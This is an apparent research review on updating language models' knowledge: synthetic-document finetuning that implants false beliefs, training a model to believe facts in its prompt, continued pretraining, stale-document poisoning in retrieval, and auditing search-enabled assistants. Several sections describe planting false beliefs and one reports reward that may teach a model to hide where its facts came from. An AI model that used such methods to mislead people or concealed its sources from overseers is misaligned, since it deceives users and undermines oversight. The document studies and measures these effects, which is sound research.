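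The researchers warned at the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Training on these documents still implanted all but the egregious claims about as well as before, even though the model could recognise the warning when asked about it. Training on conversations in which a system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true did not implant the claim. Once the researchers removed that prompt, the model answered truthfully.

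Varied training documents instilled the fact more deeply than paraphrases of a single description. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, the model trained on paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as the one trained on varied documents but much worse on related tasks, so an evaluator who asked only direct questions could not tell the two models apart.

### Belief or role-play

A model can also pass many of these tests by pretending to hold the belief. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on four belief tests from earlier work on synthetic documents when a system prompt told it to pretend that honey spoils quickly, which is false.

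The same post proposes testing situations where acting on the claim would cause harm, since a model trained to avoid harm may refuse to keep pretending. Its trial, which used the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, did not distinguish belief from pretence. No model scored above about 20%, and the pretending model scored highest. A commenter suspected that the training documents were inconsistent, which would fit the ablation results above.

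Slocum and colleagues had more success with this kind of test. In scenarios where a wrong answer would do real harm, the pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the finetuned model. It also did poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. But in the honey experiment, a warning about false training hardly lowered the pretending model's score, so a single such challenge may not expose role-play.

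### Teaching a model to believe its prompt

Ordinary synthetic document finetuning needs a separate training run for each set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts, with each document preceded by its fact in that marked part. They then gave the model false facts it had not seen in training.

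Their *belief rate* is the share of responses that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. They count a response that says "the provided facts state" as a failure, because the model is following an instruction. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without citing the prompt.

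To test push-back, they asked the model whether the false statement was accurate, then objected twice, the second time citing authoritative references. The model had to assert the claim at the start and still assert it after both objections. These results come from 80 facts with four conversations each:

| Model, with the false fact in its prompt | Still held the fact after two objections |
|---|---|
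| Original Qwen3-8B (plain prompting) | 0.6% |
| Trained to believe its prompt | 47% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 55% |

The first figure represents two conversations out of 320. Ordinary finetuning still produced firmer beliefs. In a separate comparison on 25 facts, models each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact maintained their claims more often than models produced by either version of the new method.

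The reinforcement learning result needs some caution because the reward closely resembles the belief rate, so the model may have learned to hide where it got the fact. Sutradhar and Roger therefore also used a tool that translates the models' activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". Just after a false fact in the prompt, the tool's top ten words included an average of 0.53 such words for the original model and 0.01 for the trained model, which is about the same as for true facts.

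This suggests that the trained model doesn't register the claim as false, but the marked position itself may suppress the signal. When the researchers put a different set of false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, the trained models' count was 0.31 to 0.34, compared with almost zero in the marked position. Before reinforcement learning, the count also didn't predict which facts the model would give up when challenged.

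A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the facts, but it acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. The method was also weak on events after the cutoff, which the model tended to attribute to its prompt. Most real updates are such events, so the method seems poorly suited to them.

### From false facts to real updates

Slocum and colleagues implanted true facts only as material for the adversarial probes, so it takes judgement to say how well their other results apply to real updates.

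The findings about documents should also apply to true claims, since they don't depend on the claim being false. A developer who teaches a model a new drug guideline has the same reasons to vary the documents and remove contradictions. Since warnings that a document was false didn't stop models from learning its content, a banner saying that a guideline has been withdrawn may not stop a model from learning that guideline.

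The high success rate for recent events may not carry over to real updates. Slocum and colleagues started from surprising real events and intended the false versions to say that the events didn't happen. These versions were often already plausible to the unmodified model. Teaching a model that Assad's government survived is close to teaching it that nothing changed, whereas a real update would have to teach it that the government fell. It is also unclear from the published list what the models learned, because the entry on the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers describes events that really took place.

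After the researchers implanted a false claim, the probes usually classified the original fact as false. That counts as success when the aim is to replace a belief entirely, but not in a real update, where the old answer stays correct for earlier dates. A test of depth for the change of prime minister in Japan could combine the existing measures with a question about an earlier date and a control:

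| Test | Example | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Who is prime minister of Japan? | Takaichi |
| Related task | Draft place cards for a dinner of the G7 leaders | Includes Takaichi |
| Consequence | Which G7 countries have had a woman as head of government? | Includes Japan |
| Push-back | "Official sources say it is Kishida. Correct yourself." | Still Takaichi |
| Earlier date | Who was prime minister in June 2022? | Kishida |
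| Control for push-back | The same objection to a fact that has not changed | Keeps the fact |

The control is necessary because some models change their answers whenever a user confidently disagrees. If a model abandons facts it learned before the update as often as it abandons the updated fact, the push-back result is only weak evidence about the update.

Resistance to argument is also less clearly desirable when the update is real, since the new fact may be out of date in a year. A model should keep a true fact when a user merely insists otherwise, but give it up when good evidence shows that things have changed. The finetuned models' belief in the false claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. The unmodified model's belief shifted about as far toward the false claim when the search returned the false account, so an outdated page could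 undo a correct update in the same way.

Models trained on a true update would probably also bring it up too often. When asked what true information they had recently learned, models named the implanted fact about as often as when asked what false information they had learned. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a related effect inside models finetuned on five false claims. Training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias towards the new information.

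Sutradhar and Roger found that finetuning a model on a single false fact also made it worse at telling real things from invented ones. They asked models about made-up minerals, rivers and companies, and measured the probability of the answer "real" relative to "fictional". This probability averaged 0.8% for the original model and 34% for the finetuned models. The models' confidence in real things hardly changed. Documents about a true update could cause similar damage if the language model that writes them invents experts and institutions. Training on real articles about the change would avoid those inventions, though an evaluator should still run the same check before and after the update.

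## Updating by continued training

Synthetic documents teach a model facts that someone chose beforehand. To bring a whole model up to date, a developer can instead resume its original training on newer text, such as recent web pages. This *continued pretraining* requires no list of changed facts, but the new text doesn't mark which of the model's answers it replaces, and the training can also damage answers that are still right.

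### A score for each goal

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, set three goals for such an update. The model should correct facts that have changed, learn facts that are new, and keep facts that have stayed the same. An evaluator can score each goal separately:

- *Updating* is the share of changed facts for which the model now gives the current answer. The share for which it still gives the old answer is its stale rate.
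- *Learning* is the share of new facts that the model gets right.
- *Keeping* is the share of unchanged facts that the model got right before the training and still gets right afterwards.

Here is an invented example with 100 questions of each kind. Before training, the few correct answers about changed and new facts are lucky guesses.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed facts: current answer | 5 | 15 |
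| Changed facts: outdated answer | 60 | 55 |
| Changed facts: never correct | 35 | 30 |
| New facts: correct | 5 | 50 |
| Unchanged facts: correct | 70 | 67 |

Average accuracy rises from 27% to 44%, mostly because the model has learned new facts. On changed facts, it still gives the outdated answer more than three times as often as the current one. The small drop on unchanged facts could also be the net result of ten answers lost and seven gained, so retention has to be scored question by question.

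Jang and colleagues combine the three goals in a ratio called FUAR:

FUAR = points lost on unchanged facts / (points gained on changed facts + points gained on new facts).

A lower FUAR is better, and a value of 1 means the model loses as much as it gains. The example has a FUAR of 3/(10 + 45), or about 0.05, which looks excellent despite all the stale answers.

Jang and colleagues continued training T5, a 737-million-parameter model, on 168 million tokens of news. Its accuracy on changed facts rose from 1.6% to 10.2%, but accuracy on unchanged facts fell from 24.2% to 12.9%, for a FUAR of 1.08. When they instead froze part of the model and added a small new component, it scored 12.7% on changed facts and 20.3% on unchanged ones, for a FUAR of 0.28.

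In *Carpe Diem*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2023) counted outdated answers separately. They trained T5 on six months of changes to Wikipedia and found that it gave outdated answers about as often as updated ones, at roughly 2% each. They conclude that the model failed to replace its old knowledge. However, it had given the updated answers to 2.4% of the first month's questions before training on any of the updates, so these scores are no better than guessing, and the model had too little knowledge for the test to measure staleness.

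Stale rates are more useful when they come from larger models. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B after single updates with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The updated model still gave the replaced answer to 9.8% of rephrased CounterFact questions, compared with 1.3% for the best method.

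### Six models trained on newer web pages

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, updated six open-weight models with one to eight billion parameters. They trained each on about six billion tokens of educational web pages, all from crawls made after the model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true/false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news, and compared results on questions from before and after the cutoff.

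The researchers tracked the answer to each question. *Acquisition* is the share of answers that went from wrong to right, and *forgetting* is the share that went from right to wrong. Acquisition minus forgetting is the change in accuracy, which the table gives in percentage points.

| Model | True/false, before cutoff | True/false, after cutoff | Multiple-choice, before cutoff | Multiple-choice, after cutoff |
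|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | +16.7 | +12.2 | +2.0 | +5.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | +7.7 | +5.1 | −1.0 | +4.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +7.7 | +4.8 | +3.4 | +3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +3.0 | +4.9 | −2.6 | +6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.3 | +1.9 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.5 | −1.1 | +0.2 | +1.2 |

Öncel and colleagues conclude that the models learned new facts without *catastrophic forgetting*, a severe loss of earlier knowledge. But the averages don't show how many individual answers the models lost. On true/false questions about earlier events, OLMo2-7B gained 26.0% of the answers and lost 9.3%. Across all the training settings, every ten additional answers gained came with about six lost.

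Some of these losses may be noise. A model that is guessing on a true/false question can switch between right and wrong answers by chance. Such switches would also make gains and losses rise together, so the six-in-ten figure probably overstates how much knowledge the models lost.

The questions from before the cutoff can serve as a rough control. If the training mainly taught the models about recent events, accuracy should have risen more on the later questions. It did for multiple-choice, by an average of 3.6 points. For true/false, the average gain was slightly smaller on the later questions. Much of the true/false gain may therefore come from something other than knowledge of new events, such as handling the format better. The control is rough because 60 to 70% of the web addresses in the new crawls had appeared in earlier ones, which gave the models a chance to relearn older facts.

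The researchers also wrote questions from pages published after the new training text ended. Five of the six models improved on these too, by 0.028 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.043 on the main questions from after the cutoff. The researchers take this as evidence that the models hadn't simply memorised articles. But the models can't have read about events after the new training text ended, so unless those pages mostly describe older events, part of the improvement must come from better background knowledge or guessing.

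The training did little harm to general abilities. Average accuracy on 13 other tests stayed within one percentage point for every model, and the largest drop on any single test was six points. A larger but lower-quality set of 40 billion tokens added little, and in the two models checked, performance levelled off within the first third of training. The gains remained after the models were later trained to follow instructions. But the study doesn't count outdated answers, so it measures learning and retention, not whether the models replaced facts that had changed.

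### Twenty facts in a row

A deployed model may need many updates, each of which could disturb the ones before it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another. They tested each fact with five types of question. For a fact about Zorvathine, an invented metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, the questions were along these lines:

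| Type | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does its response to cooling differ from an ordinary metal's? | It would melt |

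Strict scoring accepts only the answer to the question asked, while lenient scoring also accepts a reply that just states the fact. The gap between the two scores shows how often a model can repeat a fact but not use it.

The researchers compared training on one statement repeated in two formats with training on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. After a single update, lenient scores exceeded strict scores by 26 to 28 points with repeated statements, but by only 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Slocum and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied documents when they measured belief depth.

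The difference was much larger after all twenty updates. Qwen3-4B correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when every update used repeated statements, and 46% when every update used varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 3% and 37%.

O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, and varied the data for each stage separately to find out whether the earlier or the later training was responsible. The table gives strict accuracy on the first fact after both stages.

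| First fact taught with | Ten later facts: repeated statements | Ten later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact made almost no difference. An evaluator therefore can't tell from a test right after an update whether the fact will last, because that depends on later training.

The cause may be the size of the updates rather than the variety of the examples, since repeated statements changed the weights more. After twenty updates with varied examples, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions had also fallen from 81% to 62%, so it may have lost some of the facts because it had become weaker overall.

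### When is a fact forgotten?

O'Neill and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact. In 54 cases with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact after the last update. In the median case, the standard statement still retained 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact.

The 69% is a share of the rise in log-probability, not of the probability itself. Suppose the statement's mean log-probability per token is −4.0 before the model learns the fact, −1.0 straight afterwards and −1.93 at the end. The probability per token then rises from 2% to 37% and falls to about 15%. The statement is still much more probable than it was at first, but another answer can easily be more probable.

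Other answers often beat it. In those 54 cases the model gave 327 wrong answers, and 69% of them contained part of a fact it had learned later. This resembles parametric temporal conflict, in which a model has stored one answer but gives another, except that here the competing answer may be about a different subject.

A failed question therefore shows only that the model no longer gives the fact, not that training erased it. The likelihood signal doesn't prove that the fact is recoverable either, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they recovered none. Training on twenty short statements might make every statement of that kind more probable, so an invented statement that the model had never learned would be a useful control. Before calling a fact forgotten, an evaluator should also try asking with a cue or offering a choice of answers, and should report which tests the model failed.

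The same caution applies when a developer wants to remove an outdated fact, because the fact may remain in the model's weights after it stops appearing in replies. O'Neill and colleagues cite a study in which masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed over 70% of ROME and MEMIT edits.

### Keeping the old answer for its own dates

Kim and colleagues treat zero outdated answers as the ideal result of an update. This suits questions about the present, but an update introduces a new error if it also erases the old answer for earlier dates. Jang and colleagues accordingly count a sentence about Cristiano Ronaldo's club in 2010 as an unchanged fact, even though he has since changed clubs.

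*Specialists Learn Faster* (Zhao and Zhu, 2026) measured how often an update does this kind of damage. Zhao and Zhu trained small models on dated biographies of invented people, used several editing methods to change facts such as a person's current employer, and then asked the models about earlier years. ROME changed about 80% of the answers about the same person's past, and AlphaEdit changed 16 to 25%. Both changed at most about 4% of the answers about other people, so a test that used only other people as controls would have missed most of the damage.

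Continued training can preserve old facts better if the training data include them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) combines continued pretraining with preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. On questions that named an earlier period, its score for giving the old fact rose from 0.782 to 0.954, while direct editing reached at most 0.303. The training data contained questions about the old facts, which probably accounts for much of this advantage.

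### How earlier training affects later updates

The order in which a model first learns dated facts also affects how easily it can learn a replacement. Zhao and Zhu trained some models on each person's records in chronological order and others on the same records shuffled. The chronological models did well on the most recent records but poorly on earlier ones, even when the question named the year. The shuffled models could answer for any year.

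To update a fact, the researchers trained a model on the new answer until it became more probable than the old one. Chronological models needed 27 to 58% fewer training steps to replace a fact. Zhao and Zhu derived a formula for the number of steps:

N ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g₀‖₁).

Here *D* is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new answers, and η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. ‖g₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the first gradient's entries, which measure how strongly the new answer's probability responds to each weight. *A* is a constant fitted to the data. The number of steps increases with the gap and decreases as the response gets stronger.

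The formula's predictions had a 0.91 correlation with the observed number of steps, but the formula can exaggerate the advantage of chronological training. For the smallest models with dated records, the chronological model's gap was 1.03 times as large as the shuffled model's and its gradient was 2.02 times as large, so the formula predicts about half as many steps. The chronological model actually took a median of 53 steps, 27% fewer than the shuffled model's 73. One reason for the difference is that updates to shuffled models tend to speed up more after the first step.

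Training order also affects a model's temporal default, the answer it gives when a question names no date. One small model trained on shuffled records gave the latest answer to 25% of undated questions. It then had a short stage of training on records it had already seen, with the recent ones undated and in chronological order. Afterward it gave the latest answer to 93% of undated questions, and its accuracy on dated questions stayed at 98%. When the same records were shuffled instead, the undated score was 22%. The model had already learned the facts, so the training order changed which version it gave by default.

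An update can also include a date, as in "In 2024, she worked at PepsiCo", or leave it out. In a similar experiment with versions of software tools, chronological training saved 14 to 48% of the steps for updates that did not name the version, but only 7 to 29% for those that did.

### What replay protects

Zhao and Zhu then tried the method on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, using facts from KairosQA. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) introduced this set of over 7,000 dated questions to test whether models connect facts with the right period. For example, the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur was Mauricio Pochettino from 2014 to 2019, José Mourinho in 2020 and Antonio Conte from 2021 to 2023.

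The training covered 5,324 facts that changed between 2001 and 2023. It combined undated questions about recent years, presented in chronological order, with dated questions about the whole period and ordinary web text. The dated questions served as *replay*, older material mixed in so that the model doesn't lose it.

Accuracy rose from 42% to 98% on undated questions and from 40% to 99% on questions about past years. The training included questions and answers about the same facts, so the scores mainly show that the model memorised them. The researchers then made 170 further updates, each with either an undated prompt or one beginning "In 2023". The original model needed about 1.3 times as many steps as the chronologically trained one, and a model trained on the same text in shuffled order needed about 1.8 times as many.

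The model did much worse on KairosQA facts that were not replayed. It lost about 25% of the answers about past years that it had originally got right, whether the recent questions were in order or shuffled. Yet its accuracy on CounterFact barely changed, from 89.0% to 88.9%. The losses seem to have been on questions resembling the training material, so controls need to include past facts of the same kind that were not replayed.

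Replaying random older text may not be enough to preserve what a model knows. When Jang and colleagues mixed samples of T5's original training text into the news it was being trained on, accuracy on unchanged facts rose only from 12.9% to 13.9%, while accuracy on changed facts fell from 10.2% to 6.5%. A random sample contains very few of the facts a model knows. Replaying selected facts protects those facts better, but the developer has to choose them in advance.

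### Consolidating memories during "sleep"

In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues at Google and Cornell propose a method that stores new knowledge in separate weights from the old. It divides a model's weights into blocks that change at different speeds. Before a fast-changing block takes on new information, the method adds a few weights to a slower block and trains them to reproduce what the model could do before the change. The older weights in the slower block stay fixed.

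In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training examples about the new material. The method trains separate copies of the model on selected examples and rewards the model for writing those that improve a copy's test results.

Behrouz and colleagues tested the method on 200 passages, with 974 questions that the model had to answer without seeing the text. The original model answered 31.9% correctly, and ordinary finetuning on the passages left it at 32.0%. The full method reached 46.2%, compared with 43.2% for SEAL, an earlier method that also trains a model on its own examples. Without dreaming, the step in which the model writes its own examples, the score was 36.2%, so most of the gain came from that step.

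In another test, models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, one after the other. The version with the most consolidation stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately, while a model that relied on its prompt lost most of its gains. None of these tasks required the model to replace an old answer with a new one, so the method's stale rate is unknown.

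## Auditing a deployed system that searches and retrieves

Training cannot keep a model current to the day, so developers give their assistants a search tool, a date in the system prompt and often a collection of documents. Any of these can correct an outdated answer, cause one, or hide one from an evaluator. Auditors have to find out which part of the system is responsible.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

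On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, an editor at Wired, asked several chatbots about the attack. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened, and Perplexity suggested that the question was based on misinformation. Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

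No model could have learned of the raid in training, so any assistant that reported it correctly must have got the news from outside its weights. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a second test, on 5 January, in which CJR researchers asked ChatGPT the same question. This time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR blames inconsistent decisions about when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question.

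There are other possible explanations. Marcus got better answers within a couple of hours and suspected that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand. Perplexity said its system had flagged the question as likely fraud and so spent less computation on it. Neither account includes a log of the first replies. An auditor can't tell from the text of a reply whether the assistant skipped the search or searched and found old pages, so the auditor also needs the search log.

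### Deciding when to search

Assistants differ widely in how often they search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. System prompts explain part of such differences. When OpenAI's o4-mini was given the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. But GPT-5.3-chat with o4-mini's instructions still searched on only 169, so the model itself seems to matter more.

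*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tests whether assistants search when they need to, using 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 1% of the general-knowledge questions and at least 90% of the news questions. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions but got 38 of those 39 right, so its search tool worked.

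The wording of a question affects whether an assistant searches. About 58% of the news questions contained a temporal cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored models from −1 to 1. They gave credit for searching and answering correctly, and penalized a model for not searching when it couldn't otherwise justify a right answer. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. An audit that puts "current" or "2026" in every question will therefore overestimate how often the assistant searches when ordinary users ask questions.

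Users also make requests that depend on a change they don't mention. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this with deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March. A direct question asks whether he is alive, and an indirect one asks which veteran British computer scientists could write a foreword to a book. The study kept an indirect question only if the model had recommended the person in all three trials without search. The table gives the percentage of correct replies with each developer's own search tool and high reasoning effort.

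| Model | Deaths: direct → indirect | Departures: direct → indirect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 92 | 98.5 → 93.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 → 87.5 | 99.5 → 85.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5 → 69 | 96 → 85.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5 → 64.5 | 91 → 74.5 |

The true gap may be larger, since a model that searches may leave somebody out only because it found other candidates. Phukan and colleagues also gave the models a shared search tool and logged every query. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least three quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Higher effort helped almost entirely by making models run such searches.

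Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. Search Engine World's *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* tested 15 consumer assistants in July 2026 with 50 questions, each asked in German and English. Microsoft's Copilot gave 52 outdated or wrong answers out of 100, although it visibly searched the web, while Claude gave none. The article reports an overall error rate of 242 in 1,500, or one in six, but the 1,500 answers include some about facts that hadn't changed. On changed facts alone, the rate was 242 in 1,320, or 18%.

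### When the retrieved text is out of date

Document search often returns old versions because it ranks texts by how similar they are in meaning to the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the deadline, so similarity can't show which one is in force.

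*Stale-Document Poisoning* measures what happens when an old document reaches a model that already knows the current answer. Its 317 questions concern changed recommendations in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. Each question comes with a statement of the old recommendation and a matching statement of the new one. The poisoning rate is

wrong answers with the old document / questions answered correctly without it,

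where the numerator counts only questions from the denominator.

On medical questions, an old document shown with its year overturned 30% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document over its own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The first pair of figures is a better estimate of how far an old document misleads a model, because the second partly reflects the model following that instruction. One old document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a stronger model. Current documents corrected 97 to 100% of the medical answers that models had got wrong without them.

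The researchers then tested whether models can use dates to identify when a document stops applying. For 50 of the changes, they gave the model the same old document twice, once with an evaluation date when the document was valid and once with a later date. The score is the share of old answers on the valid date minus the share on the later date, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the date made no difference.

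| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When documents have dates but no end date, a model must have learned in training that the recommendation changed, so some of the low scores may reflect missing knowledge. An explicit end date reduces the task to comparing two dates, which is easy for a large model. Storing an end date with every document is therefore a practical remedy for developers.

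Another remedy is to reorder the search results. With one current and two old documents, ranking by both relevance and recency lowered poisoning by 4.6 to 10 points. It helped little when documents had no dates, and wrong dates could push an old document to the top.

### Checking what the model knew

An old document can overturn a correct answer only if the model would have answered correctly without it. *FutureBench* therefore tests each model on all its questions without any text before supplying a passage. It covers 3,629 questions about news events, each with a true passage, a false one and one that lacks the answer. The false passages contain invented answers that were never correct, so the results concern conflict between text and weights in general rather than outdated documents specifically.

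The main experiment compared two prompts. The *Baseline* prompt tells the model to use both sources and give the answer it believes. The *Verify* prompt tells it to check whether the passage is trustworthy, but to treat the passage as the primary basis for its answer. These are results for events before the models' cutoffs:

| Model | Adopted the false answer: Baseline → Verify | Correct with the true passage: Baseline → Verify |
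|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% → 86.8% | 77.4% → 55.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% → 74.8% | 92.3% → 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% → 87.0% | 85.8% → 64.2% |

The request to check made results worse with both true and false passages, mostly because models gave up correct answers when the passage was false and declined to answer when it was true. In the item-by-item test, the request made GPT-5.1 adopt false answers 37 points more often on questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and 14 points more often on the rest.

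Giving the passage priority seems to be the main cause. On 902 newer questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for a check produced more false answers than Baseline in all five models tested. Verify produced fewer than that prompt.

The most successful mitigation warned the model that the passage might mislead it and told it to trust its own knowledge. This restored 82.5 to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than one point. But when a model's knowledge is outdated, the same instruction could lead it to prefer the old answer in its weights to a current document. *FutureBench* doesn't measure this risk directly. The models' own answers were often right before the cutoff, and the questions after it mostly concern new events, for which a model may have no old answer.

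### Five runs on the same questions

To find the cause of stale answers in a particular assistant, an evaluator can ask it the same questions under five conditions. Some questions should cover facts that changed after the model's effective cutoff for that subject, and others should serve as controls. Each question needs a fresh conversation with no stored notes about the user. The system prompt and date should stay the same throughout.

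Here are invented results for 100 changed facts and 100 controls. For the controls, the older and newer documents agree.

| Run | Current answer | Old answer | Never correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No tools | 30 | 58 | 12 | 88 |
| 2. Search allowed | 62 | 32 | 6 | 91 |
| 3. Current document supplied | 96 | 2 | 2 | 97 |
| 4. Old document supplied | 12 | 85 | 3 | 97 |
| 5. Both documents supplied | 70 | 27 | 3 | 96 |

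In run 1 the model gives the old answer to 58 questions, though its high score on the controls shows that it can answer questions on the subject. Run 3 shows that it can use a current document. In run 4 only 12 answers are current, so the old document must have changed at least 18 of the 30 answers that were right without tools. In run 5 the model often picks the wrong version when it sees both.

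These runs show what could go wrong but not why 32 answers are still outdated when the assistant can search. For that, the evaluator sorts run 2 by what the search log contains:

| Search log in run 2 | Questions | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 40 | 22 |
| Found only old pages | 8 | 7 |
| Found old and current pages | 12 | 3 |
| Found only current pages | 40 | 0 |

The main fault is in how the assistant decides when to search, since 22 of the 32 stale answers came without a search. When it did search, 10 of 60 answers were stale. If forced searches on the other 40 questions had the same rate, about 7 of those answers would be stale instead of 22, and the total would fall from 32 to about 17. Most of the remaining errors would come from old pages in the results. The evaluator can check this prediction with a sixth run in which the assistant must search.

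A low score in run 3 would mean that the model ignores current text, perhaps because its prompt instructs it to rely on its own knowledge. If an answer is current in run 1 but outdated in run 2, the search may have caused the error. Repeating run 2 with indirect requests would show whether the assistant also checks facts it isn't directly asked about.

Outside evaluators often can't switch off search or supply documents in a consumer app. The developer's API, which lets other software use the model, usually allows both but may behave differently from the app. Amani and colleagues found that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several search queries at once in their apps, but only GPT-5.3-chat did so through the API.

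Evaluators should also check that the search log is accurate. Pathirage and Srijomkwan found that their code treated any reply from Gemini as evidence of a search, which made Gemini's measured search rate meaningless.

### Hidden dates and changing models

The date that a provider inserts into the prompt can change between runs without the evaluator noticing. Zahran and colleagues examined eleven widely used evaluation packages and found that none fixes this date by default. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between right and wrong. The average score moved much less because most switches cancelled out, but the switches still affect a diagnosis that compares individual answers.

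Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was reliably better than others. They also tested GPT-5.1 on seven consecutive days, and its score on one set of science questions varied by up to 4 points. Two runs on the same day always gave the same score, which suggests that the date caused the variation, though an unannounced change to the model during the week would produce a similar pattern.

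One recommendation is to remove the date from the prompt, or to hold it constant and report it. Removing it is a poor choice for an audit of stale answers, because the deployed assistant's prompt includes a date. It is better to keep the date where the deployed system puts it, since a date in the system prompt often has less effect than one in the question.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that providers may alter a model, or the software that runs it, behind an API endpoint that is supposed to serve a fixed version. Log-probabilities can reveal a change as small as one step of further training, but only 23% of the endpoints tested on the OpenRouter gateway returned them.

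A provider might also send only some requests to a different model, which no single reply would reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that needs 200 requests and costs under $0.16 in fees. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate on honest providers was at most 6.9%. *AgentProv* (2026) found that a provider's own system prompt can make an honest service look like a substitute in tests based on the text of replies.

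A simpler precaution is to alternate the five runs question by question, so that a change partway through affects all of them about equally. Evaluators should also record the exact model identifier and the date of every request. *AcuityBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, publishes its query dates because several of its model names don't refer to a fixed version.

### What zero stale answers in 80 questions shows

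Suppose an assistant gives no stale answers to 80 questions about changed facts. If its true stale rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037.

The evaluator can conclude that the stale rate on such questions is probably below 3.7%. An assistant that answers 10,000 of them a day could still give up to about 370 stale answers daily. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions tested, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 questions.

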